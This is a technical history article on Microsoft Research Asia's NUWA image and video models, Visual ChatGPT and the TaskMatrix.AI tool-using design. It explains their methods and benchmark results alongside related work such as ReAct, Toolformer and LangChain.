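# NUWA, Visual ChatGPT and TaskMatrix.AI: Microsoft Research Asia's work on visual generation and tool-using language models, 2021–2023

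## The research group and the state of the field before 2023

NUWA, Visual ChatGPT and TaskMatrix.AI are three projects from 2021 to 2023 by Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. NUWA is a family of models that generate images and video. Visual ChatGPT, from March 2023, lets a user talk about pictures with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which handles each request by calling separate image models. TaskMatrix.AI, proposed later that month, would extend this idea to millions of software interfaces of all kinds.

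Visual ChatGPT and TaskMatrix.AI belong to the early history of AI agents because they used a chat model to control other software within four months of ChatGPT's release. Both are based on the claim that connecting existing models can work better than training one new model for everything. The researchers had just spent two years training new models, so they knew what that required.

### Nan Duan's group

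Nan Duan was a research manager in the laboratory's Natural Language Computing Group. According to his page, *Nan DUAN (段楠)*, his background was in language, with a 2011 dissertation on statistical machine translation followed by years of work on question answering. By 2020 the group was also publishing models of program code, such as CodeBERT, and models that learn from pictures and text together, such as Unicoder-VL. TaskMatrix.AI would later need all of these, since it uses a language model to write code that operates other programs.

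Chenfei Wu is the first author of both NUWA and Visual ChatGPT. He earned his doctorate at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The publications listed on his page, *Chenfei WU (吴晨飞)*, begin in 2018 with work on visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture. Duan co-authored one of these papers in 2019. Wu then moved to generating pictures.

Jian Liang of Peking University shares first authorship of NUWA with Chenfei Wu. Shengming Yin is first author of NUWA-XL, the long-video model, and second author of Visual ChatGPT. Yaobo Liang is first author of TaskMatrix.AI, on which Chenfei Wu, Ting Song and Wenshan Wu are equal contributors. Xiaodong Wang, another co-author of Visual ChatGPT, dates that project in his CV to February and March 2023, a much shorter period than the NUWA models took.

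| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | GODIVA, the group's first text-to-video model |
| November 2021 | NUWA, one model for images and video |
| July 2022 | NUWA-Infinity, for images and video of any size |
| October 2022 | ReAct, and the first release of LangChain |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Toolformer |
| 8 March 2023 | Visual ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
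| 22 March 2023 | NUWA-XL |
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI announces ChatGPT Plugins |
| 29 March 2023 | TaskMatrix.AI |

In March 2023, two days after the Visual ChatGPT paper, Weights & Biases' *Microsoft Introduces Visual ChatGPT* still treated GPT-4's ability to read images as a rumour. Three weeks later GPT-4 had been released, and Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *TaskMatrix.AI*, named it as the most suitable model for the centre of their system. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT Plugins, its own way of connecting its chatbot to outside services, six days before their paper. That gap is probably too short for one to have prompted the other, but the general idea was already public when TaskMatrix.AI appeared.

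### Models, prompts and APIs

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and the same model can translate a sentence, summarise an article or answer a question.

Most foundation models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. Its central operation is attention, which computes how much weight to give the other tokens when updating each token's representation. In "Anna gave the dog its dinner", a good model gives "dog" a large weight when it processes "its". Long inputs are a problem because, if every token attends to every other, doubling the input's length quadruples the computation needed for attention.

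This is especially a problem for video. *GODIVA* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the group's first model, turned each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 visual tokens. Each token is an entry from a learned codebook of 10,000 and stands for a small patch of the frame. Ten frames make 2,560 tokens, so full attention would cover about 6.6 million pairs. *GODIVA* instead let each token attend only along its own row, its own column and its own position in earlier frames. By the paper's formula, this reduces the work to the order of 2,560 × (10 + 16 + 16), or about 108,000 pairs.

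GODIVA is an autoregressive model, meaning that it generates its output piece by piece, each piece conditioned on those before it. If *t* is the text and *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the visual tokens, the model learns the probability

*p*(*z* | *t*) = *p*(*z*₁ | *t*) × *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁, *t*) × *p*(*z*₃ | *z*₁, *z*₂, *t*) × …

and picks the tokens in that order, 2,560 times for one short clip. A separate decoder then turns the tokens back into pixels. Chatbots write text in the same way, one token after another.

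A diffusion model instead generates an image or video by removing noise in many steps. In training, the developers add noise to real pictures and the model learns to remove it. To draw a red bus, it starts from pure noise and, guided by the words "a red bus", removes a little at a time until a bus is left. Duan (2023), in *Frontier Review of Multimodal AI*, argued that autoregressive models capture how the parts of a picture depend on one another and can produce outputs of varying length, but are slow. Diffusion models, in his view, are faster because they work on the whole picture at once, but they need a size fixed in advance and are worse at relations between parts. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *NÜWA*, stayed with the autoregressive method and trained one model on both images and video, which earlier systems had kept apart. The group switched to diffusion for NUWA-XL.

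A prompt is the text that a user or a program gives to a language model. It may contain an instruction, some background, or a few solved examples. If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually supply the French. The model's weights do not change, so prompting a model to do something new takes much less computation than training it.

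An API, or application programming interface, is a defined set of commands through which one program uses another. Liang and colleagues give the example of `open_local_file`, a command that takes a file's name and a mode. Given "example.txt" and "w", it opens that file for writing, or returns an error if it cannot. The calling program depends only on what the command takes and returns, not on how it works inside. A language model can write such commands because they are lines of text.

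### Tool use, agents and fixed pipelines

A language model uses tools when it calls outside programs or models to do part of a task. An agent is a system in which a model chooses an action, receives the result and decides what to do next, until it judges the task done. Tool use alone does not make a model an agent, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A model that calls a calculator once in the middle of a sentence uses a tool, but it does not run in a loop where the result could change its next action.

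The ReAct paper describes an agent formally. At step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ. The context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) is the sequence of observations and actions so far. The agent chooses its action according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on the context. In a language-model agent, the context is a growing piece of text and the model is the policy.

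In a fixed pipeline, the programmer chooses the steps rather than the model. Software that always captions a photograph, then translates the caption, then reads it aloud is a fixed pipeline, even if a neural network does each job. A single project can use both fixed pipelines and planning by a model. Liang and colleagues describe a general system in which the model plans, but in one demonstration they enlarge a picture to 2048 by 4096 pixels by repeating four steps that they had defined beforehand. The result may look just as clever to a user, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can plan.

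### ReAct, Toolformer and LangChain

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), named for "reason" and "act", gave language models a simple way to act as agents. The researchers, at Princeton and Google, let the model produce both actions, which affect the outside world and bring back an observation, and thoughts, which are free text that only adds to the context. Their main model was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Instead of retraining it for the main experiments, they put a handful of human-written examples in the prompt for it to follow.

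For questions of fact, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. Suppose the question is which of two magazines is older. The model writes a thought that it should search for both, then writes a search for the first. The program runs the search and pastes in the opening sentences of the page. The model writes down the first magazine's starting year, 1844, then searches for the second and finds 1989. It writes a thought comparing the two years and answers with the first magazine's name.

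On FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, ReAct was right 60.9% of the time, against 56.3% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing but cannot look anything up. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, ReAct did slightly worse, at 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read through 200 of the HotpotQA attempts by hand, which made the reason fairly clear. ReAct reasoned badly more often, sometimes repeating the same thought and action in a loop, and 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. But none of its failures came from invented facts or reasoning, which accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures.

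ReAct looked better on tasks that centred on taking actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of tasks, against 45% for the best prompt with actions but no thoughts. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct completed 40% of tasks and the action-only method 30%, while expert humans completed about 60%.

Why ReAct worked is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, not to the mixing of thoughts with actions. Even swapping in synonyms hurt performance. This objection weakens the explanation for ReAct's success more than the case for using its loop of thought, action and observation. Engineers kept using the loop, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for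 Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still describes it. But ReAct's scores are weak evidence about a system whose prompt contains no such examples.

Toolformer took the opposite approach and changed the model. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, most of them at Meta, wanted a model to learn for itself when a tool helps. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and prompted it to scatter possible API calls through ordinary web text. They ran the calls and then kept only those that made the following words easier to predict. Write *L*⁺ for the model's prediction error on the following words when it has the call and its result, and *L*⁻ for its error without the result, taking the lower of the error with no call at all and the error with the call alone. A call survives if

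*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. Finally they fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further, on the text with the surviving calls left in.

One example in the Toolformer paper is a sentence about 400 people out of 1,400 passing a test. Just before the percentage, the model writes a call to the calculator, 400 / 1400. The software pauses the model, runs the division and inserts 0.29, and the model then writes "29%". On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4%, against 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size. The search tool helped less. Toolformer scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, well below GPT-3's 65.9%.

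Toolformer had five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a translator and a calendar. It could not chain them, because Schick and colleagues had generated the calls for each tool separately, so the training text had no examples of one tool's output being used as another's input. In the tests, they also allowed at most one call per input. Toolformer could not, for example, get today's date and then use it to look up who currently plays for a football club. It also could not reword a search that had failed. By the definitions above, Toolformer used tools but was not an agent.

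Harrison Chase, a software developer, released LangChain in October 2022 as an open-source Python library. It was an engineering project and reported no experiments. A developer gives each tool a name and a short description of its use. The library writes these descriptions into the prompt, asks the model to reply in a ReAct-like format, extracts the chosen action from the reply, runs the matching function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. It can also include the earlier conversation in the prompt. By early 2023 a programmer could connect a language model to a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter in an afternoon.

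LangChain's standard agent differed from the research it drew on in two ways. Developers could add a tool by describing it, without training the model, which suited models that outsiders could reach only through OpenAI's API. The agent also worked from these descriptions alone, without solved examples of the task, so ReAct's best results are weak evidence of how well it would perform. Both points apply to Visual ChatGPT, which runs on LangChain.

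### What language models could not do with images

All of this work relied on text. Schick and colleagues explicitly required each tool's input and output to be text, and the ReAct experiments used Wikipedia articles, a text game and the text of an online shop's pages. ChatGPT could not take images as input or generate them. The models that could handle images were each built for specific tasks. Stable Diffusion generated images from text descriptions, and other models wrote captions or estimated depth. None of these models, including NUWA, could hold a conversation or work out that a request required several models in sequence.

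360's *SEEChat*, which describes a Chinese model that can discuss images, lays out two ways to close the gap. One is to build a natively multimodal model, designed from the start to take in images as well as text. Two examples from early 2023, Microsoft Research Asia's KOSMOS-1 and Google's PaLM-E, a model for robots, could read images but answered only in text. The other way is to connect existing models.

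Duan's group built Visual ChatGPT as a system of separate parts rather than a single model, and Duan later made the general argument for this approach under the name "compositional AI". Adding a new kind of input to a single model takes new data and, according to Duan, training from scratch, while a system made of parts can gain an ability when a part is added. He acknowledged that a language model that reads only text has to receive every picture as a description, which leaves out much of what is in the picture.

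## NUWA: one family of models for images and video

Wu and colleagues trained NUWA on images and video together because they expected its tasks to benefit from both kinds of data. The model covers eight tasks. It generates images and video from text or from a sketch, meaning a map that labels each region as sky, road and so on. It also completes partial images, continues videos from their opening frames, and edits images and videos following written instructions.

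### One grid for text, images and video

NUWA puts all its data into a three-dimensional grid, with dimensions for height, width and order in time. A text of up to 77 tokens takes a 1 × 1 × 77 grid, an image of 336 by 336 pixels takes 21 × 21 × 1, and a four-second video of ten frames takes 21 × 21 × 10. The same network can process images and videos because an image is treated as a video with one frame.

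The visual tokens come from a VQ-GAN, a separate network that the researchers trained beforehand. Its encoder turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a list of 256 numbers. The program compares this list with the 12,288 entries of a learned codebook and keeps the number of the nearest one. If *E*(*I*)ᵢ is the encoder's output for patch *i* of image *I*, and *B*ⱼ is entry *j* of the codebook, the token is

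*z*ᵢ = arg minⱼ ‖*E*(*I*)ᵢ − *B*ⱼ‖²

A decoder rebuilds the image from the chosen codebook entries, so NUWA has to predict only 441 entries per image instead of the roughly 340,000 values that make up its pixels.

GODIVA had used an older tokenizer, a VQ-VAE, which is trained to reproduce each picture pixel by pixel. A VQ-GAN is also trained to match the picture's features in an image-recognition network, and to rebuild pictures so that a second network can't distinguish them from real ones. This favours realistic pictures over exact pixel accuracy. Wu and colleagues applied the VQ-GAN to each video frame separately, so that images and video would share one codebook.

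### 3D Nearby Attention

A ten-frame video has 21 × 21 × 10 = 4,410 tokens. With full attention, the model would compute attention for 4,410², or about 19.4 million, pairs of tokens. NUWA's 3D Nearby Attention lets each token attend only to a block of 3 × 3 × 3 positions around it, which reduces the total to 4,410 × 27, or about 119,000 pairs.

GODIVA's method of attending along rows, columns and time would need about 229,000 pairs for the same video. It also skips diagonal neighbours. If a ball moves sideways between two frames, its old and new positions differ in both place and frame, so GODIVA cannot connect them in a single step. NUWA can, provided the ball has not moved far. More distant connections build up over the decoder's 24 layers, as each layer spreads information a little further. Because the text is short, NUWA always attends to all of it.

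### Training and results

Wu and colleagues trained NUWA on three tasks at once: generating images from text (2.9 million image–text pairs), continuing videos (727,000 videos), and generating video from text (241,000 video–text pairs). In each task, the model learned to predict the next visual token. It had 870 million parameters, and training took two weeks on 64 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

Most of the results use Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network first turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its content. If the lists for the real images have mean *μ*ᵣ and covariance Σᵣ, and those for the generated images have mean *μ*₉ and covariance Σ₉, then

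FID = ‖*μ*ᵣ − *μ*₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better, and two sets with the same statistics score zero. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the same formula to the output of a network that processes whole clips, so unnatural motion raises the score. FID-vid is a related measure for video. None of these metrics measures whether a picture matches its text, so the researchers also used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption.

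On MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, NUWA scored an FID of 12.9, far better than the 27.1 of CogView, a Chinese model of the same year. XMC-GAN, an older type of generator, did better than both, at 9.3. Wu and colleagues argued that NUWA's pictures looked more realistic than the samples in the XMC-GAN paper, but a few pictures are weaker evidence than a score over a whole test set. NUWA's lead over CogView depended on fine detail. When the researchers moderately blurred all the images before measuring, CogView scored better, at 13.9 against 15.7.

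NUWA generated 60 images for each caption, and CLIP picked the best one. CLIP similarity was also one of the reported scores, on which NUWA beat CogView by 0.3429 to 0.3325. Wu and colleagues had measured the effect of such selection in the GODIVA paper. Selecting GODIVA's videos with CLIP raised their CLIP score from 22.82 to 24.02, close to the 24.23 scored by real videos. Human judges also preferred the selected videos, so the selection did improve them, but GODIVA's tiny clips were still easy to tell from real footage. NUWA's small lead on CLIP similarity is therefore weak evidence that it was better than CogView.

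The video results do not have this problem. On BAIR, a set of clips of a robot arm pushing objects, NUWA predicted the rest of a clip from one frame with an FVD of 86.9, compared with 94 for the best earlier model.

Wu and colleagues also tested the two main ideas behind NUWA, nearby attention and joint training. In generating video from sketches, nearby attention used less computation than full attention and had a better FID-vid, 27.79 against 35.21. GODIVA's kind of attention came close, at 29.18. To test joint training, they trained versions of NUWA on different combinations of tasks and had them generate video from text. The version trained only on that task had an FID-vid of 52.98, and the version trained on all three tasks had 47.68. Training on images helped with video, though adding images without the video-continuation task made FID-vid slightly worse.

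The researchers used different versions of NUWA for image comparisons and ten-frame video. The version for image comparisons used 32 × 32 tokens per image, because more tokens give better pictures, but it could generate only four frames of video. The ten-frame version was limited to 21 × 21 tokens per frame.

### NUWA-Infinity: images of any size

*NUWA-Infinity* (2022) addresses this limit on size. The model divides a picture into patches of 256 tokens, each covering 256 by 256 pixels. It generates the patches one after another, and the tokens within each patch one after another as well. If *p*ₙ⁽ᵐ⁾ is token *m* of patch *n*, and *y* is the text or image that the user supplies, the probability of the whole picture *x* is

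*P*(*x* | *y*) = ∏ₙ ∏ₘ *P*(*p*ₙ⁽ᵐ⁾ | *p*₍₁…ₙ₋₁₎, *p*ₙ⁽¹…ᵐ⁻¹⁾, *y*)

As written, this formula makes every patch depend on all the earlier ones, which would soon require too much computation. NUWA-Infinity instead caches the network's internal results for earlier patches. For each new patch, it uses only the results from patches up to two away, and it deletes results once no later patch will need them. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the size of the picture. Some information from distant patches still gets through, because each neighbour's cached results depend on its own neighbours. Without the cache, Block-FID, the average FID over blocks of a large image, rose from 10.21 to 15.80. For images four times as long as those in training, it rose from 23.62 to 38.32.

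The order of generation also matters because text runs in one direction, but a user may want to extend a picture to the left or upwards. During training, NUWA-Infinity learns four orders, such as column by column from the left or row by row from the bottom. It can combine them to extend an existing picture on all sides. An earlier autoregressive model that had learned only one order could not extend pictures to the left.

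The most striking output is an image of 38,912 by 2,048 pixels in the style of *Along the River During the Qingming Festival*, a Chinese scroll painting. It is 19 times as long as any training image and consists of about 311,000 visual tokens. It is good evidence that the method can generate images much longer than those it was trained on. But because the model was trained only on 128 overlapping sections of one version of that scroll, the image shows very little about what else the method can draw.

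The comparison with MaskGIT, a model that fills in many tokens at once, is more informative because both models were trained from scratch on the same 85,000 landscape photographs. NUWA-Infinity had a Block-FID of 9.71, against 24.33 for MaskGIT, and at four times the training length the gap widened to 15.65 against 45.76. Block-FID scores each block separately, so it does not measure whether distant parts of a picture fit together, which readers can judge only from the sample images.

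NUWA-Infinity was much less general than NUWA. The researchers trained a separate model on each of four datasets: the scroll, landscape photographs, landscape videos and the cartoon *Peppa Pig*. They attributed this to a shortage of high-resolution data. Generation was also slow. A version that produced all the tokens of a patch at once was 95 times faster, but its Block-FID was much worse, at 92.34 against 10.05 for the normal version of the same size. The researchers suggested combining autoregressive and diffusion models to get both speed and quality.

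### NUWA-XL: long videos from keyframes

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed the next model, *NUWA-XL*, to generate videos of thousands of frames. It used diffusion throughout. Earlier systems learned from short clips and made long videos one segment at a time, basing each segment on the end of the last. Errors build up this way, and such models never learn how a scene changes over several minutes.

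NUWA-XL starts with an outline. A diffusion model generates 16 keyframes spread over the whole video. A second one takes each pair of neighbouring keyframes as the first and last frames of a new 16-frame sequence and fills in the 14 between them. There are 15 gaps, so the video now has 16 + 15 × 14 = 226 frames. Filling the 225 new gaps in the same way gives 226 + 225 × 14 = 3,376 frames. In general, with *L* frames per pass and *m* levels, the length is

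(*L* − 1)ᵐ + 1

The gaps at each level are independent, so the model can fill them all in parallel. It also needs far more text than a single sentence, because every frame in a pass has its own prompt and the prompts get closer together at each level.

Yin and colleagues tested NUWA-XL on *The Flintstones*, using 166 episodes and captions that another model had written for every frame. They compared it with Google's long-video model Phenaki and with FDM, a diffusion model that extends videos step by step. FDM did not accept text, so they built their own version that did. In the table, all videos are 128 pixels wide, and lower values are better throughout.

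| Model | FID, 16 frames | FID, 1,024 frames | FVD of short clips, 1,024 frames | Time for 1,024 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenaki | 40.14 | 48.56 | 622.06 | 259 s |
| FDM, with text added | 34.47 | 43.24 | 618.42 | 453 s |
| NUWA-XL | 35.95 | 35.79 | 572.86 | 26 s |

FDM made slightly better frames than NUWA-XL in 16-frame videos. At 1,024 frames, the other two models' frames had become clearly worse and NUWA-XL's had not, as one would expect if errors were building up in the other two. NUWA-XL's motion got worse in longer videos but still scored best. FVD is averaged over 16-frame clips, so it does not measure whether a character still wears the same clothes a minute later. Yin and colleagues support their claim of that kind of consistency with sample frames.

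The speed comes from working in parallel. A 16-frame pass takes 7 seconds, so three levels in sequence should take about 21, close to the 26 that Yin and colleagues measured. The total work is not much smaller, because 1,024 frames still take roughly 70 passes at 14 new frames per pass. A user without enough GPUs to run those passes in parallel would lose most of the advantage. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they had tested the model on only one cartoon series. Staying consistent is much easier for a model that has learned one cast and one drawing style than for a general video generator.

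### DragNUWA: steering with drawn paths

Text is a poor way to describe exactly how something should move. *DragNUWA* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) generates video from a starting image, a text and paths the user draws. In one example, the image shows someone surfing on what could be water or snow. The text specifies which, and an arrow to the right makes the surfer go that way. Without the arrow, the surfer would go left.

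Ordinary videos do not come with drawn paths, so the researchers had to extract them. A separate model estimated the optical flow, meaning how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves between frames. From this they sampled up to eight paths per video, starting from points spread over the whole frame so that the paths would not all fall on large, fast objects. They first trained DragNUWA with the complete optical flow, which makes the task easier, and then with only the sampled paths. The model also learned camera movements that nobody had labelled. For instance, paths that point outwards from the centre produce a zoom.

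DragNUWA has 1.6 billion parameters and generates 16 frames of 576 by 320 pixels, or four seconds of video. The paper claims "superior performance" but supports this only with example videos, not scores or measured comparisons with other systems. The examples make it plausible that the method works, but they cannot show how often it fails.

By this time the group had begun to build on existing models. NUWA-XL started from the weights of an existing text-to-image model, and DragNUWA used a ready-made image autoencoder and CLIP's text encoder. Visual ChatGPT, released two weeks before NUWA-XL, needed no new training.

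### Releases and reception

The NUWA and NUWA-Infinity papers link to the same Microsoft code repository. The NUWA-XL and DragNUWA papers linked only to project pages when they appeared.

The survey *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (Kumar, Bhandari and Maragatham, 2025) describes NUWA as a unified framework for text, images and video that needed much more computation than GODIVA. It mistakenly classifies NUWA as a generative adversarial network. NUWA's generator is an autoregressive transformer, and only its tokenizer uses adversarial training. Another survey, *Video Is Worth a Thousand Images* (Waseem and Shahzad, 2025), credits NUWA-Infinity with improving resolution through its two levels of generation. It also lists the model among those that struggle with complicated prompts, such as a man walking a black dog while a blue car comes the other way.

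NUWA-XL's outline-first method gets the most attention. Melnik, Ljubljanac and colleagues (2024), in *Video Diffusion Models*, list NUWA-XL among the few models of its time that reached 1,024 frames. *LongLive* (2025), a paper on a system for generating long videos in real time, says that NUWA-XL creates keyframes and fills the gaps in parallel. It also notes that methods from this period often need heavy computation.

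### What the researchers built next

Duan reportedly moved to StepFun, a Chinese AI company, and later to the retailer JD.com. StepFun's *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) describes a text-to-video model that has 30 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as NUWA, and generates up to 204 frames. Like NUWA, it compresses video into a grid and models space and time together, but most of its components are different. Step-Video-T2V is a diffusion model, and its grid holds continuous values instead of codebook entries. It also uses full attention, which NUWA had avoided because it required more computation and gave worse results. Step-Video-T2V limits the computation by compressing video eightfold in time and 16-fold in height and width, whereas NUWA encoded every frame separately. A follow-up model, described in *Step-Video-TI2V Technical Report* (2025), accepts a starting image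 along with the text, as DragNUWA did.

Chenfei Wu and Shengming Yin joined Alibaba's Qwen team and returned to still images. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) concentrates on writing legible text in pictures, in Chinese as well as English, which image generators had long done badly. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that generates images and edits them on instruction within a single model, which was one of NUWA's aims in 2021. It too drops the codebook and token-by-token generation, and instead uses a diffusion transformer that works on a highly compressed image.

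Diffusion models now dominate video generation, but some recent systems have revived the autoregressive approach by using diffusion to generate each stretch of video as a continuation of the last. A model that learned to continue real footage then has to continue its own imperfect output, which is the problem NUWA-XL was designed to avoid. *StreamDiT* (2025) describes one remedy, self-forcing, which trains the model on its own predictions.

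Generating long videos remains difficult in 2026. OpenAI's Sora reached one minute in 2024, but making a video longer than those a model was trained on still reduces quality. *Diff-VF* (2026) tested this with HunyuanVideo, an open model from Tencent, and found that the images visibly deteriorated, while one common remedy left too little movement. *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) and *Recency Forcing* (2026) address the same problem, and both cite NUWA-XL.

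## Visual ChatGPT: a language model that directs vision models

In *Visual ChatGPT*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts and a program that connect an existing language model to 22 existing image tools. The language model receives filenames and descriptions instead of images, and it replies with text that the program turns into tool calls.

### The yellow flower

In the paper's main example, a user uploads a photo of a yellow flower, asks for a red flower "conditioned on the predicted depth of this image", and then asks for a cartoon version of it. A depth map is a picture whose brightness shows how far each point is from the camera. The map keeps the flower's shape and position but not its colour, so an image generator that follows it can draw a red flower in the same pose.

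The program saves the photo under a random name, then adds a made-up exchange to the conversation in which the user gives the filename and the model confirms that it has received the image. The model then calls three tools. The filenames in the table are invented and shortened.

| Tool | What runs | Input from the language model | Text it gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict Depth On Image | MiDaS, which estimates depth | `image/a1.png` | `image/b2_depth-of_a1_a1.png` |
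| Generate Image Condition On Depth | ControlNet, which makes Stable Diffusion follow a map | `image/b2_depth-of_a1_a1.png, a red flower` | `image/c3_from-depth_b2_a1.png` |
| Instruct Image Using Text | InstructPix2Pix, which edits a picture on instruction | `image/c3_from-depth_b2_a1.png, make it a cartoon` | `image/d4_edit-of_c3_a1.png` |

The model then stops calling tools and writes a reply containing the last filename, and the user gets the cartoon. This text doesn't record whether the new flower is red. If ControlNet had drawn a blue one, the language model would have received the same kind of filename and continued in the same way.

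The user also did much of the planning. The request names the depth map, gives the operations in order and ends with "step by step", so the model only had to match three phrases to three tools. Working out that it should use a depth map to keep a flower's shape would have been much harder.

### The Prompt Manager

The Prompt Manager describes tools, images and results to the language model in text. It starts with general rules that require the model to use tools for images instead of answering from the conversation, use exact filenames, never invent filenames or image content, and reply in a fixed format. The program finds the tool's name and input by matching the reply against a text pattern, so it cannot run a tool if the reply is in any other format.

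A description of each tool follows, giving its name, when to use it, its inputs and outputs, and sometimes an example. The depth-to-image tool, for instance, takes the path of a depth map and a description of the new picture, separated by a comma. The descriptions have to distinguish similar tools. For example, replacing a dog with a cat and redrawing the whole picture as a painting both change an image, but they need different tools.

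Filenames record where each image came from. The paper's example is `image/ui3c_edge-of_o0ec_nji9dcgf.png`. Here `image/` is the folder, `ui3c` identifies the new image, `edge-of` is the operation, `o0ec` is the tool's input image, and `nji9dcgf` is the original image at the start of the chain. The language model can therefore identify the new image as an edge map of `o0ec` without access to the pixels.

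Finally, the program adds a reminder to every user message that the model should look at images with tools rather than imagine them. The added text ends with "Thought: Do I need to use a tool?", which is phrased as the start of the model's own reply. The model continues with either "yes" and a tool call or "no" and an answer. After each tool result, the program adds "Thought:" again, so the model has to choose again between calling a tool and answering.

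Wu and colleagues define one step of the system as

*A*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ = ChatGPT(*M*(*P*), *M*(*F*), *M*(*H*₍₁…ᵢ₋₁₎), *M*(*Q*ᵢ), *M*(*R*ᵢ⁽¹…ʲ⁻¹⁾), *M*(*F*(*A*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)))

where *i* counts rounds of conversation and *j* counts steps within a round. *M* is the Prompt Manager, which turns everything into text. *P* stands for the general rules, *F* for the tools, *H* for the earlier rounds, *Q* for the current request and *R* for the reasoning so far in this round. *F*(*A*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) is the result of the latest tool call. The output is either another tool call or the final answer.

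### What the paper tested

Despite its name, Visual ChatGPT used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI text-completion model related to ChatGPT. The system ran the model through LangChain and cut the conversation history to 2,000 tokens. Running all 22 tools took four Nvidia V100 GPUs. Sixteen of the tools form eight pairs, in which one tool extracts something from a picture, such as its edges, depth or a person's pose, and the other generates a new picture from the result. The other six are for captioning pictures, answering questions about them, generating them from text, removing objects, replacing objects, and editing pictures on instruction.

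The longest demonstration is a 16-round conversation in which the user mixes ordinary chat with requests to generate, edit and answer questions about several images. Some requests need more than one tool.

Wu and colleagues also tested removing parts of the prompt. Without a tool's name, the model guessed names until it found a real one or the program failed. Without a clear description of when to use each tool, it confused changing an image's style with replacing an object. Without the input format, it passed the wrong parameters. Without the forced question, it sometimes answered from the conversation instead of looking at the image, and the program took its whole output as the final reply. Removing the worked example did no harm in the case shown, because the model worked out the right call from the conversation.

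These tests show what each part of the prompt is for. However, the paper gives only one conversation per removed part and no success rates, so we know that each failure can happen but not how often it does, or how often the complete system fails.

### Measurements by others

*ChatHuman* (2024), a paper on a system for analysing and generating human figures, tested Visual ChatGPT with a different set of 22 tools, for tasks such as estimating a person's pose. Visual ChatGPT called these tools successfully 25% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 75% of the time with GPT-4. On three further tools, the figures were 29% and 87%. GPT-3.5 correctly decided whether to use a tool at all only about half the time. The original system used text-davinci-003, which was not tested, so its success rate remains unknown. But changing only the language model roughly tripled the success rate, so performance clearly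 depends heavily on that model's quality.

GPT-3.5 did far better in a similar system for satellite images. In *Remote Sensing ChatGPT* (2024), it planned the right tools for 94.9% of requests, slightly more than GPT-4 did. The two papers used different tools, prompts and requests, so neither 25% nor 95% can be taken as the general success rate of this design. The satellite figure also covers only planning, not whether the tools gave correct results.

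Osco, de Lemos and colleagues (2023), in *The Potential of Visual ChatGPT For Remote Sensing*, had Visual ChatGPT describe 515 aerial photographs and assign each to one of 17 classes. It chose the right class 38.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. It invented details in some descriptions, such as a person in a red shirt and black shorts in a desert, and a tractor in a meadow, which it then classified as farmland. The test was harsh for the image models, which had not been trained on aerial photographs, but it was a fair test of whether the language model would catch their mistakes, and in these cases it did not.

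### Is it better to connect models than to train one?

Wu and colleagues decided against training a multimodal chat model for much the same reasons that Duan later gave. Such a model would need large amounts of data and computation, and it might have to be retrained for each new kind of input. Their alternative also depends on text being able to convey what the language model needs to know about an image.

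The premise about cost was reasonable for a model trained from scratch. NUWA, which could not hold a conversation, had already taken two weeks to train on 64 A100 GPUs. Microsoft's code page for the project, *TaskMatrix*, suggests a version of Visual ChatGPT with only captioning and image generation for a single 15 GB GPU, though other organisations had paid to train the models it used. But a team could also train a competitive model for image questions without starting from scratch. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, attaches an existing image encoder to an existing language model and trains the combination further. On *MM-Vet* (2023), a test with 218 questions about 200 images, the best version of LLaVA scored 32.9%, while a system of connected tools scored 27.9% with GPT-3.5 and 44.6% with GPT-4.

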